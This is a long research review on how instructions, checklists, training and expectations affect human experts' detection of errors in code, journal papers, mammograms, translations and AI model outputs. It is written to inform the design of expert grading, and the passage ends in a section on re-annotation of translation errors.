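Besides looking for bugs, reviewers comment on confusing names, duplicated code and poor structure, which are often easier to see than a line that fails only under attack. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), a study that observed reviewers whom others had recommended as great at the job, found that even they used opportunistic rather than systematic strategies to understand and evaluate a change. Reviewers also give disproportionate attention to files that appear earlier, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research.

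Security flaws are easy to miss under these conditions. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 practitioners, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked which issues they focus on during review, only 9 mentioned security. After the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always consider it. The paper also quotes a senior developer at Microsoft who had seen quite a few reviewers comment on formatting while missing security issues.

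The spread of AI-written code may make this more common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes human reviewers shifting toward high-level review, with authors or AI tools checking the code first. An expert who brings this habit to grading AI-written programs relies on someone else to have read the individual lines.

### A short security instruction

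In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether an instruction could redirect reviewers' attention. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. Seventy-one percent had at least three years of professional development experience, and 65% reviewed code daily.

The researchers planted two vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task in advance found both flaws before reading any checklist.

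The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and asked all of them to take the review seriously and assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group received no further guidance. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two received the same security instruction and a checklist to work through item by item. One of these groups used a general checklist of 22 questions, adapted from a 78-item list by the software security foundation OWASP. The other used a tailored checklist of seven questions, all relevant to the program. Both checklists included questions that could lead a reviewer to the planted flaws.

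| | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Security instruction and general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Security instruction and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the raw counts. The paper gives the last figure in the table as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%, and the count of 28 is consistent with the paper's total of 80 people who found the weak algorithm.

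The short instruction raised detection of the logged password by about 43 percentage points (rough 95% confidence interval 27 to 60) and of the weak algorithm by about 40 points (19 to 60). The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for it.

Across the three instructed groups, 84 reviewers found at least one of the two flaws and 33 found neither. In the uninstructed group, 8 found at least one and 25 found neither. The instructed reviewers were therefore about three times as likely to find a flaw (72% versus 24%). Braz and colleagues say that reviewers who focused on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who succeed for each one who fails, and they were about 2.5 in the instructed groups and 0.32 in the uninstructed group.

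A single multiplier also hides a large difference between the flaws. The security instruction alone made reviewers about 15 times as likely to find the logged password, but only about three times as likely to find the weak algorithm. The figure of 15 is imprecise because only one uninstructed reviewer found the password. If two had, it would be about half as large.

### Missing attention and missing knowledge

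After the review, the researchers revealed both flaws and asked participants why they had found or missed them. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the logged password most often said they had focused on something other than security (nine mentions). They also cited overlooking the code (six) and lacking knowledge (four). One participant had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but added that they would probably have missed the flaw anyway. The one uninstructed reviewer who caught it worked at a bank that sends staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

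Uninstructed reviewers who missed the weak algorithm mentioned a lack of knowledge or experience more often (ten times) than a focus on other matters (five times). Three reviewers said detecting this kind of flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

With the security instruction, reviewers gave different reasons for missing the logged password. Six mentions were of overlooking it, and only one was of focusing on other matters. Most of those who missed the weak algorithm still blamed a lack of knowledge or experience (seven mentions). The instruction apparently got reviewers to think about security, but it didn't give them the knowledge that MD5 was unsafe.

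This may be why the checklists added nothing measurable. The instruction had already directed reviewers' attention to security, and a question about the algorithm's strength is little help to someone who thinks the algorithm is strong. One reviewer with a checklist said they had judged MD5 "a good choice". Checklist users who found the weak algorithm but didn't credit the checklist usually said they already knew about the problem (15 mentions). An item stating that MD5 is broken might have helped reviewers who didn't know that, but its writer would have to know in advance which mistakes to expect.

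Of the 76 participants who received a checklist, 32 considered it helpful. One had missed the data going into the log until a checklist item prompted them to look again, and another searched online for how strong MD5 was. But a few participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the tailored checklist. For the weak algorithm, a rough 95% interval for the checklist's effect, compared with the instruction alone, runs from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 28. The researchers had calculated the sample size needed to compare instructed with uninstructed reviewers, not to compare the instructed groups with each other.

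Review time doesn't seem to explain the main result. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, but the instruction still had a significant effect after the researchers adjusted for review time.

Instructions have a similar effect on people writing code. Braz and colleagues describe a study in which Naiakshina and colleagues had 40 computer science students program a way to store passwords. None of the 20 students whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 explicitly asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

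### False alarms and other defects

Every participant reviewed the same flawed program, with no sound version for comparison, so the results include hit rates but not false-alarm rates. Reviewers could comment on any line and may have reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, but the paper does not include a count of these. The team has released *Data and Material for 'Less is More'* (2022), which might allow a later analysis to count them.

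The missing false-alarm rate could be high. Suppose uninstructed reviewers would report an imaginary vulnerability in 1% of sound programs. If the instruction had only lowered their criterion for reporting one, the change that raised hits from 3% to 46% would also have raised false alarms to about 29%. The participants' explanations make such an extreme case unlikely, since a reviewer who is thinking about architecture probably has no unreported doubts about the log, but they don't establish that false alarms stayed low.

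The researchers also used pilot tests to remove other design and implementation problems from the code. This made the two vulnerabilities easier to study, but it meant the experiment could not measure whether reviewers who concentrated on security missed other defects. An instruction that helped reviewers find leaked passwords could have made them worse at finding an incorrect calculation, for example.

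The instruction named a broad class of flaw, which gave reviewers more direction than "look for errors" would have. Code reviewers normally expect to look for defects, and nobody asked the comparison group for an overall verdict, so its instruction wasn't purely holistic. For expert graders, the result is therefore most relevant to choosing between an open-ended review and a search for a named class of error. It supports naming a class only if the experts know enough to recognize errors of that kind.

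Dropouts add some uncertainty. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 165 completed it, and the researchers excluded 15 of those. People who finish an unpaid review may be unusually diligent, and a long checklist could drive away different people than a short instruction would. Among the remaining participants, the researchers found no significant differences in experience across groups.

### Warning reviewers after a first attempt

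An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did include another kind of defect. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 participants review code for managing employees' vacations. The code contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by not checking what users typed in.

In one version, the program inserted an employee's ID directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter text that changed the query. This is SQL injection, a textbook security flaw. In the other version, employees could buy a negative number of vacation days, and the program would credit them money instead of charging them. Both versions also contained an ordinary functional bug that appeared only in an unusual case.

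After the first review, the researchers defined software vulnerabilities for participants, asked about their security knowledge and practices, and then warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, without revealing its type or location. Participants who thought they had missed it could review the code again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
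| Found after the warning, of those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Never found | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

Of the 80 reviewers who had missed the vulnerability, 20 found it after the warning. The warning helped most with the familiar-looking flaw. Most people who missed the negative number still didn't see it after learning that the code contained a vulnerability, so knowing that an error exists is not always enough to find it.

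Participants' explanations for discovering SQL injection late suggest that the warning worked in two ways. Participants mentioned 13 times that they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Three other mentions came from people who had noticed the problem in the first review but were not confident enough to call it a vulnerability. The warning made them more willing to report a doubt they already had.

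In the first review, 76 participants found the ordinary bug and 70 did not. None of those 70 reported it in the second review. This could be because the security warning drew their attention away from other bugs, but some of them may have skipped the second review, and the rest had already missed the bug once.

Some reviewers also mistook the functional bug for the vulnerability, an explanation that came up eight times among participants who never found the negative-number flaw. These reviewers had found a real error, so they would have counted as successful if judged only on whether they accepted or rejected the code. However, finding the functional bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability, so there is little evidence that the bug generally distracted people.

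The before-and-after design can't isolate the effect of the warning. Participants who reviewed the code again had more time and had just answered questions about security, and no comparison group reviewed it again without a warning. The total number of discoveries also couldn't fall, because only people who had missed the vulnerability could change the count. The later experiment avoided these problems by giving separate groups their instructions before a single review.

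### Checklists and assigned perspectives in software inspection

Before modern code review became common, many organizations used formal inspections, in which several people examined a document separately and then met to combine their findings. In the 1990s, researchers tested whether inspectors did better with a checklist or a specific role. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested this with 48 graduate students. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers.

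Teams of three inspected the requirements for two control systems, a water-level monitor and a car's cruise control. The water-level document contained 42 known faults and the cruise-control document 26, all of which had arisen naturally. Every inspector received a list of fault types. Some teams had no further help, and others had a checklist of detailed questions. In the remaining teams, each inspector followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

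The table shows the average share of known faults each team found, calculated from the published results for individual teams.

| | No further help | Checklist | Assigned procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals | 26% | 16% | 38% |

The assigned procedures produced the best results even though they covered only about half the faults that the checklist did. The checklist was no better than the bare list of fault types, and was significantly worse among the professionals. Each average for the professionals comes from only four team inspections, so the exact differences are unreliable. However, the methods ranked in the same order among the students.

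Porter and Votta attribute the advantage to systematic procedures and a clear division of responsibilities, which their experiment changed together. A panel of experts could copy this arrangement by having one check an answer's calculations and another its sources, but an expert working alone and given only one of these roles might miss everything outside it.

The meetings were less useful. Among the professionals, discussion added an average of 5.0% of the known faults but lost 6.7% that an inspector had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked inspectors out of correct complaints, or that inspectors may have forgotten what they had noticed. Expert graders who discuss outputs should therefore keep a record of their individual findings.

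The inspectors' forms had a place to mark a reported fault as a false positive, but the published results contain only detection rates. *Less is More*, by Braz and colleagues, summarizes a study of undergraduates by Oladele and Adedayo in which inspectors with a checklist found more issues and produced 50% fewer false positives than those without one. This would be a real improvement in discrimination, since a lower criterion for reporting issues would have increased both. But *Less is More* also lists several studies that found no significant advantage for checklists in efficiency or the number of defects found.

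More recent work hasn't settled the disagreement. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) recruited 70 developers, most of whom had little or no experience of code review. Each reviewed one small change and two large ones, with no guidance, an ordinary checklist, or a guided checklist that led them through the code step by step. The guided checklist was associated with finding more defects in the small change, and the ordinary checklist was associated with better results in one of the large changes. Participants performed poorly under all three conditions, and the researchers found no strong overall relationship between guidance and performance. Neither performance measure, the share of defects found or the number found per minute, accounts for false alarms.

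The comparison groups may explain part of the conflict. Gonçalves and colleagues told all their participants to look only for functional defects, Porter and Votta gave every inspector the same list of fault types, and the relevant comparison group in *Less is More* already knew to look for vulnerabilities. In each case, the checklist was compared with instructions that already told reviewers what kind of problem to find. A checklist could look much more effective compared with a request for a general opinion, but part of that gain would come from telling reviewers what kind of problem to find.

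## Error detection by peer reviewers and radiologists

Reviewers for scientific journals work under something close to a holistic instruction. Martyn (2011) writes in *Peer review* that editors ask them to comment on a paper's originality, reliability and value, so checking for errors is only part of the job. Radiologists who read screening mammograms have the much narrower task of looking for signs of cancer in images that nearly always show none. Researchers have counted the errors that experts in both professions miss. Most of the peer-review experiments measure how reviewers perform under ordinary instructions, while the radiology studies also show what can happen when experts have a reason to expect an error.

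### Planted errors in journal papers

In 1998, Godlee and two colleagues published a randomized trial they had run at a general medical journal. They took a paper the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, according to Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), and Martyn, who helped run the trial, recalls that many found none.

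The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they must sign their reports. Neither change affected the number of weaknesses they found, but reviewers who couldn't see the names were less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.5, 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.0). Seeing the names apparently made reviewers more willing to reject a paper without changing how many weaknesses they noticed.

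Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomized trials. Reviewers received the journal's standard guidance and knew that the papers were part of a study. On the first paper, before any training, they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*). Reviewers differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors, so a reviewer one standard deviation below the average found fewer than one major error.

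Most reviewers nevertheless correctly recommended rejecting the paper. Among those who went on to review a second paper, 70% had recommended rejecting the first. A reviewer can therefore reject a bad paper while missing most of its flaws. This may be good enough for a developer who needs only accept-or-reject labels, but not for one who wants to know which errors a model makes.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper. This can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors. Reviewers noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with less than 40% of those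 who didn't.

### Training and stricter verdicts

After reviewing the first paper, one group of BMJ reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. The workshop and the package both covered what editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomized trial. The training went beyond an instruction to look for flaws, because it also covered how to recognize them.

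On the second paper, two to three months later, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, workshop participants 2.96 and home-study reviewers 3.14. On the third paper, about six months after that, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37. These differences were no longer significant after adjustment for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. Training did not significantly change how long reviewers spent on a paper.

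The effect on verdicts lasted longer. Home-study reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper more often than untrained reviewers did (92% against 76%), and the gap was almost the same on the third (91% against 74%). They may have learned to put more weight on the errors they found, which would be good for papers this poor, or they may have become harsher toward papers in general. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial has no false-alarm rate and can't distinguish these possibilities.

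Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their research. This fits the code-review evidence, in which a reminder did little to help people who didn't know how to recognize the flaw.

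### Beginners with a narrow task

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, measured both kinds of mistake. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. After online training, each used a tool called COBPeer to check one manuscript for specific reporting gaps, such as missing details about how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Each also compared the manuscript's primary outcome, the main result the trial was designed to measure, with the one in the trial's public registration. A difference meant that the trial's researchers had switched outcomes, possibly because the original one was disappointing.

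The manuscripts had already gone through ordinary peer review, so Chauvin and colleagues could check whether any of the journal's reviewers had raised the same problems. Pairs of systematic review experts provided the reference verdicts. The d′ and c values in the table come from the published rates.

| | Ordinary peer review | Beginners with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete reporting** | | |
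| Hit rate | 20% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 39% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about −0.1 | about 1.4 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.8 | about −0.4 |
| **Switched primary outcome** | | |
| Hit rate | 11% | 61% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 23% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 0.8 | about 1.0 |
| Criterion (c) | about 1.6 | about 0.2 |

For incomplete reporting, ordinary reviewers complained about complete and incomplete items at nearly the same rate, so a complaint was almost no evidence that an item was incomplete. The beginners using the tool raised more false alarms but were far better at telling the two apart. For switched outcomes, d′ was only slightly higher with the tool, and the main difference was that beginners reported a switch much more readily. The tool therefore seems to have improved discrimination for incomplete reporting but mostly lowered the criterion for reporting switched outcomes.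 The comparison for switched outcomes is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the hit rates are wide, at 3% to 26% for ordinary reviewers and 44% to 77% for beginners.

Some of the false alarms probably came from a difference in standards. The tool counted an item as incomplete if any required detail was missing, while the reference experts did so only if the gap was a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review. Graders with a detailed checklist could flag too many flaws in model outputs for the same reason, even if every complaint is accurate.

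The study does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the two groups contained different people with different training and tasks. Journal reviewers had to judge a whole paper, and Chauvin and colleagues counted any item the reviewers did not mention as a pass. Some reviewers may have noticed a gap but thought it too minor to mention. The beginners had one narrow task, which they were supposed to finish within 30 minutes.

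Requiring the comparison with the registration may have been important. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial that tried to reduce discrepancies by sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration, but this had no detectable effect. Reviewers who receive a source document may not check it unless checking is part of the task. Judging many things at once may also make each judgment worse. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing this in human reviewers, and notes that AI reviewers were also better at finding flaws when asked for errors than when asked for a whole review.

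People can miss most errors even when directly asked to find them. In another experiment, researchers asked 260 journal readers, from medical students to professors, to search one article's tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning results or statements that could not all be true. The article contained 39 discrepancies, and readers missed 95.3% of them, finding roughly two each on average. The readers were volunteers the researchers had approached in person, and they may have put in less effort than paid graders would.

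### Rereading mammograms after a diagnosis

Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening mammogram but before the next one is due. Radiologists reread the earlier mammograms to find out whether the screening missed these cancers. They classify a cancer as missed if the earlier mammogram shows a sign that should have led to further tests. Other interval cancers left only a faint trace on the earlier mammogram, or none.

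The second reading can follow several designs. In a blinded review, the radiologist doesn't know which women later developed cancer. In an informed review, the radiologist knows and may also have the later image, which shows where the tumor appeared. In intermediate designs, the radiologist knows that the set contains many cancers but not which images are the cancer cases. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) examined whether the design affects the estimated share of missed cancers, using data from Norway's screening program for women aged 50–69.

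At one busy screening center, researchers slipped the earlier mammograms of 21 women with interval cancers into radiologists' daily work, at most one a day, with the labels changed so that the images looked current. The radiologists didn't know that a review was under way. With this method, 3 of the 21 cancers (14%) counted as missed, compared with 6 (29%) in the center's usual review. In the usual review, radiologists knew they were rereading past mammograms, and about one image in five came from a woman with an interval cancer. The usual review may lead to more detection, but the difference is only three cancers and could easily be due to chance.

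In a separate comparison involving 59 interval cancers, the share counted as missed depended on both what the radiologists saw and how the researchers combined their verdicts. The most lenient method counted a cancer as missed if any one reviewer selected it. By that method, 13 (22%) counted as missed when reviewers saw the cancers mixed with normal mammograms, and 20 (34%) when they saw them without normal images. Stricter methods gave figures as low as 7%.

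A radiologist who knows that a tumor appeared later can find more real signs of it in the earlier image, because they have a reason to study a faint shadow they would otherwise pass over. If they have the later image, they also know exactly where to look. But healthy breasts contain faint shadows and small calcium deposits too, and the radiologist may mistake one of these for the start of the tumor.

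Reviewing only cancers hides how often radiologists mistake a harmless feature for a sign of cancer, because the set includes no healthy women for them to flag wrongly. If 22% of the cancers had left a real sign, and radiologists mistook a harmless feature for a sign in 15% of the others, they would call 34% of the cancers missed, matching the higher figure in the comparison of 59 cancers. They would also reach 34% by correctly finding real signs in that share of the images. Including normal mammograms helps to distinguish between these explanations.

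Interval cancers reveal only some of the errors in earlier readings. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports a retrospective review in which Hoff's team classified 24 of 81 interval cancers (30%) as missed. The team also classified 26 of 123 cancers that screening detected (21%) as missed on an earlier mammogram. A developer who regrades only the outputs that users complained about could similarly overlook errors that nobody had noticed yet.

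### How common experts expect errors to be

An instruction to look for flaws can also imply that flaws are common. Signal detection theory predicts how this belief should affect a reviewer who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible. If p is the share of outputs the reviewer expects to be flawed, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.2. If they expect half of the outputs to be flawed, their best criterion is 0, which gives a hit rate of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. If they expect 10% to be flawed, it rises to about 1.8, and the rates fall to 11% and 0.8%. The formula treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a reviewer who worries more about missing flaws should flag more outputs than this.

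Real experts may respond less strongly. The mammogram comparisons are consistent with an effect of expectations, since radiologists judged that more cancers had been missed when they knew that cancers were common in the set. But the radiologists in the special review also knew it was a review, and may have read more carefully as a result. To separate these effects, researchers would have to tell experts different base rates, keep the images and the rest of the task the same, and count both hits and false alarms on normal images.

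In peer review, a weaker hint had no clear effect. In the trial by Godlee, one group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study, while another group received the same paper under the same conditions but did know. The trial found no significant differences between its groups in the number of weaknesses they noticed. However, reviewers who know they are in a study don't necessarily expect many errors.

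Some BMJ reviewers searched for the test papers and found that the originals had already been published. According to Schroter and colleagues, some of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realized that someone had deliberately added errors and looked harder for them. Expert graders may also interpret a flaw-seeking instruction in different ways, unless they are given an honest estimate of how common flaws are.

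### Applying the results to long model outputs

A long model answer, like a journal paper, can contain several errors of different kinds, and a grader can reject it without finding them all. But the planted-error papers contained unusually many serious mistakes. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, they would notice at least one 95% of the time. If there were only one such error, they would miss it 71% of the time. The high rejection rates in the BMJ trial are therefore weak evidence of how often experts would reject an otherwise sound answer with a single subtle flaw.

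Extra graders would help. If each independently had the same 29% chance of finding an error, two would together find about half of the errors, and three would find 64%. The actual gain would probably be smaller because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous problems, such as biased randomization. Assigning each grader a different class of error, as in the software-inspection experiments, could reduce this overlap.

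The exact detection rates are unlikely to apply to experts reviewing model outputs. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, and Martyn notes that hardly any have training in reviewing. They must also consider whether a paper is original and important. A paid expert checking a model's answer for factual errors could do much better, though an expert checking a long answer outside their specialty could do worse. The mammogram percentages are even less likely to apply because they depend on how often an early tumor is visible in an image.

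The difference between informed and blinded review is relevant to expert review of model outputs. Developers often send experts outputs that earlier raters disagreed about or that an automated judge flagged. Experts who know this have a reason to suspect a flaw, as informed radiologists do. But a radiologist rereading a mammogram from an interval cancer case knows that the woman developed cancer, while an expert looking at a disputed answer may have no independent proof of a flaw. Mixing disputed and undisputed outputs without labeling them would make it harder for experts to treat the dispute itself as evidence of an error.

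## Marking errors compared with scoring overall quality in model outputs

People who evaluate AI-generated text usually either score each output overall or mark its errors. Scoring resembles following a holistic instruction, and marking errors resembles following a flaw-seeking one. Several research teams have applied both methods to the same outputs, so their results are more directly relevant to expert graders than results from audits or mammograms. But raters who mark errors also record their answers in a different form and often take longer, and researchers turn those answers into scores differently.

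### Crowdworkers who mark errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) made an early comparison of the two methods in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

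The researchers then estimated how much each kind of marked error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points, breaking a formatting or length requirement by 0.76, and going off topic by 0.60. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35 points, less than half as much as breaking a formatting or length requirement, and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it by 0.21.

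The people giving overall scores may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not cared much. The estimate also depends on how accurately the other group marked errors, and those raters agreed with one another less about factual errors than about any other kind. Unreliable marks would make factual errors seem to matter less to the overall score than they did.

Another experiment suggests that the error marks were very unreliable. Hosking and colleagues told the models to write in various styles, including cautious and assertive ones, and collected 1,500 new outputs. They checked about 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

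| Style of output | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every mark was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 57% of the factually wrong outputs in the cautious style, 21% in the ordinary style and 9% in the assertive style. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style and acknowledge that their own verdicts were not strictly unbiased. They also took the most common answer from several crowdworkers, so an error that only one person noticed would usually not be counted.

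Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when outputs were worded confidently, even though their instructions listed factual errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned only 60 pence for each pair of outputs, which gave them little reason to research every claim. An expert might recognize a false statement without looking it up, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many errors experts would miss.

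The crowdworkers also marked errors that were not there. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired an output with a request it had not been written for. The crowdworkers correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often, although neither error depends on the request. The researchers suspect that the crowdworkers formed a bad first impression and assumed the output contained other errors. If so, an overall judgment can influence error marking even when the instructions ask raters to consider each kind of error separately.

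Marking errors may also influence overall judgments. According to an appendix to the paper, the people who marked errors then gave each output an overall score. For almost every kind of error, these scores were more closely related to the error marks than scores from people who had never seen the error list. The researchers call this a priming effect, but the relationship could also be stronger because the same people gave both the marks and the scores, and someone who disliked an output could have marked it down on both. Marking errors first did not make raters much harsher or more lenient overall. The two groups' average scores differed by at most 0.13 points for each of the four models and for the human writers.

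Crowdworkers asked to mark errors can mark many passages that have none. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowdworkers compared short summaries with longer descriptions and marked passages they thought contained errors. Experts checked 20 marks for each type of error and found that slightly over half of the marked passages had no error. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers marked information they couldn't quickly find in the longer text. Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, so careful graders would probably do better.

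### Two ways to judge a translation

Machine translation researchers have compared overall scoring with error marking by professionals. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a regular competition between translation systems, and for several years its raters gave each passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Other researchers use shorter scales, such as one from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 6 ("perfect meaning and grammar").

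Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for marking errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a professional translator highlights up to five errors per passage and chooses a type for each, such as mistranslation or grammar. The translator also labels each error as major if it could mislead the reader, or minor if it is only a blemish. A "neutral" label lets translators record a personal preference without lowering the score. The translator doesn't give an overall score.

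The researchers calculate the score by adding up points for the marked errors. A major error usually counts for 5 points and a minor one for 1, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores 7, and a passage with no errors scores 0. Minor punctuation errors count for 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyze counts for 25.

### Changed rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations from the 2020 WMT competition. They also collected overall scores on the 0–6 scale from crowdworkers and a separate group of professional translators. Each comparison included ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. The table gives the rank of each set of human translations under each method.

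| Human translations | Original WMT scores | Crowdworkers' overall scores | Professionals' overall scores | Professionals' MQM marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | not ranked | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

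The rankings differ greatly between the WMT and MQM columns, but the difference can't be attributed to marking errors from those two columns alone, because the raters changed along with the method. The WMT raters were crowdworkers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The Chinese-to-English raters also compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

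The professionals' overall scores make it possible to separate some of these changes. They produced almost the same rankings as MQM. For English to German, only two neighboring systems swapped places, and for Chinese to English, the only difference was a tie. By contrast, crowdworkers and professionals produced quite different rankings even though both used the same 0–6 scale. The choice of raters therefore seems to have affected the rankings much more than the choice between scoring and marking. The separation isn't perfect, because the overall scores and the error markings came from different professionals.

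The method mattered more for individual passages, where the correlation between professionals' overall scores and MQM was only about 0.5. With that correlation, the two methods would put about three out of four pairs of passages in the same order, ignoring ties. Averaging over more than a thousand passages hides most of these disagreements in a system's ranking, but a developer who needs a reference label for each output can't rely on averaging. Some of this disagreement would also occur between two groups using the same method. For Chinese to English, the harshest of the six MQM raters gave an average of 6.3 error points and the most lenient gave 3.5, although their mixes of work were similar.

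The paraphrased German translation is an example of sound work that looks unusual. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as possible while keeping its meaning. The WMT raters ranked it last, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. The gap between the paraphrase and the machine translations was larger under MQM, and Freitag and colleagues suggest that having to mark each error helps raters avoid penalizing a translation for not being literal. A flaw-seeking format could therefore reduce some false alarms, because the rater has to identify an actual error.

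### More time and more marks

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem of separation in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*. They re-evaluated English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition, which the original raters had assessed using Error Span Annotation (ESA). Under ESA, raters mark errors as major or minor, without choosing a type, and then give an overall score. Newer versions keep this combination. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), for example, raters mark errors in several translations on one screen and then score each one.

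In-house raters repeated the ESA task with additional examples of errors. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but translation experience was not required. Thirteen professional translators used a new protocol called RATE, which has ten main error types, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

| | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Major errors | Minor errors |
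|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| In-house raters, ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professionals, RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

The RATE total also includes 0.33 errors per passage so slight that even native speakers might overlook them.

With nearly the same protocol, the in-house raters spent about four times as long as the original raters and marked five times as many errors. Comparing only the original raters with the professionals would have made the new protocol seem to cause a sevenfold increase. The professionals marked about 40% more errors than the in-house raters, but almost all of the extra marks were for minor errors. They may have found subtle mistakes that the in-house raters missed, or been more willing to report small imperfections. The counts are not enough to tell which, because nobody independently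 checked whether the marks were correct.

### Errors missed on the first pass

Even professional annotators miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators passages that already contained MQM marks, which they could delete, change or add to. Some of the marks were their own from an earlier pass and others were a colleague's, but the researchers did not tell them which. The table gives the number of changes per 100 earlier marks.

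| Earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, Chinese to English | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Their own, English to German | 10 | 6 | 41 |
| A colleague's, Chinese to English | 25 | 13 | 59 |
| A colleague's, English to German | 21 | 12 | 55 |

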